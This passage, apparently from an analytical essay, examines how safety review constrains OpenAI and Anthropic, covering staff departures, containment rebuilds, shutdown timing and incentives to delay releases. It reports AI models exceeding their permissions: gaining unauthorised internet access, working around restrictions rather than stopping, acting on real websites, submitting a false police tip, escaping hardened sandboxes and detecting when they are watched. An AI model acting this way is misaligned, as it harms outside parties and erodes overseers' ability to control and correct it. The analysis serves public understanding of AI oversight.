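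Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still tell it something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders have no good way to judge which account is more accurate.

The effect on colleagues depends partly on who is right, but also on how much they know about the rule the three supposedly broke. Employees who know exactly what the rule is can follow it and still report a danger, while those who know only that three people lost their jobs after dealing with METR may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff precisely what they may share and with whom. The law gives them limited reassurance, because California's protection for staff who assess critical safety incidents covers reports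 to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate, and METR is neither.

OpenAI kept working with METR and six weeks later named it as one of the four organisations that would work inside the company. These assessors rely partly on what employees tell them, so OpenAI has to persuade its staff that they can speak frankly to outsiders like METR.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the same week and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method he thinks no longer works for more capable AI. He praised his former colleagues but said OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and was not careful enough. As an example, he cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in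 testing.

Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that no single error can cause a catastrophe. He argues that people in other industries already know how to work this way. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

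Robinson was a named insider. His criticism fits the distinction between faults a company can undo and faults it can't, since OpenAI couldn't undo a break-in at another company. He left the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so even its firmest refusal to launch evidently didn't reassure him. His criticism is consistent with that decision, because a company can stop one bad launch and still be moving too fast.

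An AI company could copy the nuclear industry's slow planning and layers of backup now, but it doesn't yet have the failure rates that nuclear engineers use to decide how many layers are enough.

### Anthropic restricts its own tests

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests. Staff had accidentally given them internet access, so they hadn't escaped from a sandbox. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic at first argued that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if staff followed certain safeguards. It described these safeguards in a 186-page report published in August, days before OpenAI described its pause.

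On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

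In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm, but when monitoring takes two months to detect a fault, nobody can stop it in the meantime.

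The suspension probably cost Anthropic little revenue, since it affected tests and not products. It was a loss for the testers because an agent working on an imitation of the internet may behave differently from one on the real thing, particularly if it can tell the difference. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports that Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in September that models are getting better at detecting when people are watching them. Cutting off the internet makes an evaluation safer for outsiders but may make a good result less convincing.

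The suspension also did not cover ordinary internal work, where some of the unintended actions had occurred. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff relied heavily on Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. A company gives up much more when it restricts a model its engineers use every day, so such a restriction would have been a harder test of the company's risk function.

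Some of Anthropic's employees had already criticised it in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He attacked the company's safety practices, and Curi reports that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Their willingness to do so under their own names is a good sign for the company's culture, though the concerns, if correct, reflect badly on its safety practices.

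Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, posted in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei, the company's chief executive. The friction differs from that at Credit Suisse, where the business side played down the danger. Amodei describes the danger in much the same words as his critics, but they disagree about how much Anthropic should give up while its rivals carry on.

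### A faster switch and a wider doubt

OpenAI spent the autumn rebuilding the systems that had failed in July. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an offline setting for training and testing. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings. The review was more than paperwork because it found serious holes before frontier training resumed.

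On 18 November OpenAI set out its safety measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It uses sandboxes to contain models during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely when employees start using them, and adds protection against misuse once customers have access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes safety measures for AI in development in three stages"), reports that training now takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research work, staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

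The 35 seconds the switch takes are a small part of the time a dangerous run might continue. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system was meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 more minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. A model could therefore run for about an hour before anyone ordered a stop. Automatic stops remove this wait in the cases they cover. In other cases, the decision is left to people who may be reluctant to interrupt an expensive run.

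OpenAI's new safety requirements could slow its releases, a company spokesperson told Axios, but many insiders apparently want the company to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

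Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't check what they know or whether they have other grievances. Worried people are also more likely than satisfied people to talk to a reporter, so two dozen interviews can't show how common the worry is. But Coxon, Robinson and Hubinger had said similar things under their own names. The report is decent evidence of a serious disagreement at both companies, though weak evidence of how many people are on each side.

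Neither company denied the disagreement in its reply. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its new requirements.

Some of Mills's sources favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only what those models help to produce. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This approach would also weaken outside scrutiny, since some of the embedded assessors can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

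### What made stopping affordable

The decisions of August and September are evidence that review can constrain what an AI company does. OpenAI halted research that its staff wanted to do, delayed its largest planned training run and refused to sell a finished model. Credit Suisse's risk staff had limits, reports and a committee, but they never restrained the bank's business with Archegos to a comparable degree.

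But OpenAI made both decisions in unusually favourable conditions, and conditions can greatly change how much managers value a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model may have a fault that would cost its maker $4 billion in lost customers and lawsuits, and that a month's delay would let staff find and repair it. Before any accident, managers put the chance of such a fault at 2%, so the delay is worth $80 million to them. After an accident at their own company, they raise their estimate to 15%, and the same delay is worth $600 million.

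| | Delay costs $300 million | Delay costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No recent accident (delay worth $80 million) | Release | Release |
| Recent accident (delay worth $600 million) | Wait | Release |

The managers wait in only one of the four cases, though the model could be equally dangerous in all of them. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks like that case. The refusal came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had three other new models to sell. OpenAI named the attack and the evidence about Astra's abilities as the two developments that made its safety work more urgent in August. Nobody outside the company can tell what it would have done about Astra without the attack.

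Some evidence suggests that review can also work in quieter times. In May 2025, Anthropic put its third level of safeguards into effect. The next month, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for biology, the company set out stronger safeguards and more testing. Neither company needed an attack on a third party to prompt it. But both mainly added protection to a product they went on selling, which costs much less than holding back a product or a training run.

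Stopping may also become harder. In early September both companies were aiming for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has since gone public. Amodei said after the listing that Anthropic would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough in its models' safety, and he promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. A bad quarter has not yet tested that promise. There is political pressure too, as President Trump has called demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

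Both companies' written rules allow them to carry on if a rival does. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and then announce the adjustment publicly. Both companies could therefore loosen their rules when a rival pulls ahead, which is when they would lose the most by stopping.

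Researchers push in the other direction. Pay for the most sought-after has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi argues that their scarcity gives them enormous leverage over their employers. She reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Freedman thinks even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, keeping those researchers made up for part of what OpenAI lost by pausing.

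In the terms used for banks and spacecraft, these researchers are a productive asset, but one that can resign. Executives can overrule a risk department without losing their processors, but a researcher they overrule may quit. This makes some warnings at AI companies harder to ignore than those of a credit analyst at a bank. But the leverage belongs to particular people rather than to the risk function. A safety specialist who is easy to replace has little of it, and everyone will have less if AI takes over more of the research.

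Public announcements also make safety review look more successful than it is. If safety staff objected to 20 projects in a year and executives stopped 2 and announced both, outsiders would hear about the 2 objections that succeeded and none of the 18 that failed. A company could correct this by publishing how many times its safety staff asked it to stop something and how often it agreed, without sensitive details. The most informative cases would come from months when there had been no recent accident, a rival was ahead, and the company had nothing else ready to sell.
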